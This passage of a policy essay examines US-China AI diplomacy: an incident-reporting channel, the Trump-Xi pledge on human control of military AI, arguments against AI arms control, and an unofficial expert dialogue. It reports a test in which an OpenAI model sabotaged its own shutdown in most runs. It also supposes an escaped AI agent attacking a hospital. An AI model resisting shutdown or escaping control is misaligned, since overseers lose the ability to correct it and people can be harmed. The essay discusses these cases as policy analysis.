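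The September announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents it would cover or what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks an AI agent that broke into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

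Such a channel could be useful even without much trust. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked a Chinese hospital, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might suspect a lie, but it would have an explanation to check before it retaliated. The channel would help little with a deliberate attack, which the attacker could also describe as an accident.

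Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called for keeping AI under human control but did not mention the military. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling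 for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a similar account to Xinhua's.

Even Bessent's version would allow a great deal, because it doesn't define "major" and a person who approves a machine's proposal without examining it is still involved. The false report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 passed through an analyst and several officers, so the incident would not have broken the agreement. In Patell and Guest's terms the agreement is cheap talk, although they think regular meetings can help by showing a rival that a government's intentions have not changed. Trump said the next day that the two countries could build safeguards together and also that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

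### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think negotiated limits would weaken the United States. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that published the article, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. They expect that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not.

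They also think that nobody could verify such a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief or help with a phishing attack without any change in a country's inventory. A treaty might even help a country that cheated, because it would learn about the other side's systems through inspections. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. Instead of a treaty, they want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, software and skilled people. They cite independent estimates that the United States has five to ten years before its control over these supplies becomes much less effective.

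They are largely right that limits on what a model can do would be hard to verify. Patell and Guest, who are far more open to restraint, also think verifying such limits would be extremely difficult.

But Dodge and Hochberg's remedy, stricter export controls, depends on controlling the same inputs that they say nobody can inspect or cap. They acknowledge that the present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of tender documents found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg treat the leaks as proof that a treaty would fail, but think stricter enforcement could fix export controls. If American officials could learn to track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could probably help monitor a limit on very large data centres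 too. A treaty would still be harder because, unlike export controls, it would need Beijing's consent to inspections.

The historical cases only partly support their argument. They themselves say that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond, so better inspection would not have saved the treaty. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme that followed the American renunciation of such weapons in 1969 is a better example of undetected cheating. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty with on-site inspections, although Washington later accused Russia of violating it.

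Cheating also matters less for some agreements than for others. A government that secretly let AI launch its nuclear weapons would gain little and would expose its own people to an accidental war, so it has reason to keep a promise not to do this even without monitoring. A government that hid an AI incident would lose a chance to calm a crisis. Agreements on these two issues meet Jervis's condition that being exploited should do a state little harm. Dodge and Hochberg's argument is therefore much stronger against a ban on autonomous weapons than against the promises Trump and Xi have discussed.

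Their claim that Beijing strongly prefers AI arms control also does not fit the record well. Chinese diplomats have called for restraint in general terms since 2021, but they avoided the subject in Switzerland in 2024 and did not endorse the Seoul document that year. Officials in Beijing seem to suspect that American proposals are a trap, much as Dodge and Hochberg suspect Chinese ones are.

Dodge and Hochberg treat the rule of law as an American handicap, since it keeps the United States from cheating. Patell and Guest would use the rule of law to make American promises more believable. A law passed by Congress is harder to break in secret than a president's assurance, and a foreign government can watch the courts and the press to see whether the United States is obeying it. China would find it harder to reassure others this way.

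Dodge and Hochberg do not consider whether going as fast as possible might frighten China into attacking, the danger Patell and Guest want to reduce. They report a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. They conclude that controlling the spread of such models is incredibly important. But if the models might resist the people who build them, China has its own reason to want them under control, and the two countries have something to negotiate about.

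### The unofficial US-Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese experts have been working on narrower questions since October 2019, when Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Brookings (2025) describes the same core teams meeting through two American administrations, in third countries or online. This steady contact helps a little with the problem that intentions change, because the experts remain when governments change and can explain to new officials what earlier ones meant.

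Sisson and other participants from both delegations have published joint work in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In September 2026 Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Proposals about uses avoid part of Dodge and Hochberg's objection, because they do not require anyone to count or cap AI models. Cheating is still a problem, since an outsider can seldom see how an army uses its software. Neither government has to adopt the experts' proposals.

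The dialogue has also shown how much groundwork an official agreement would need. Early on, the participants found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms, so the two teams wrote parallel glossaries. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* gives the American definitions. The experts did not have to settle on one meaning for each term, but treaty negotiators would. "Human control" might be the hardest to agree on, because in China it includes control by the Communist Party, while the American directive is concerned with the judgement of commanders and operators.
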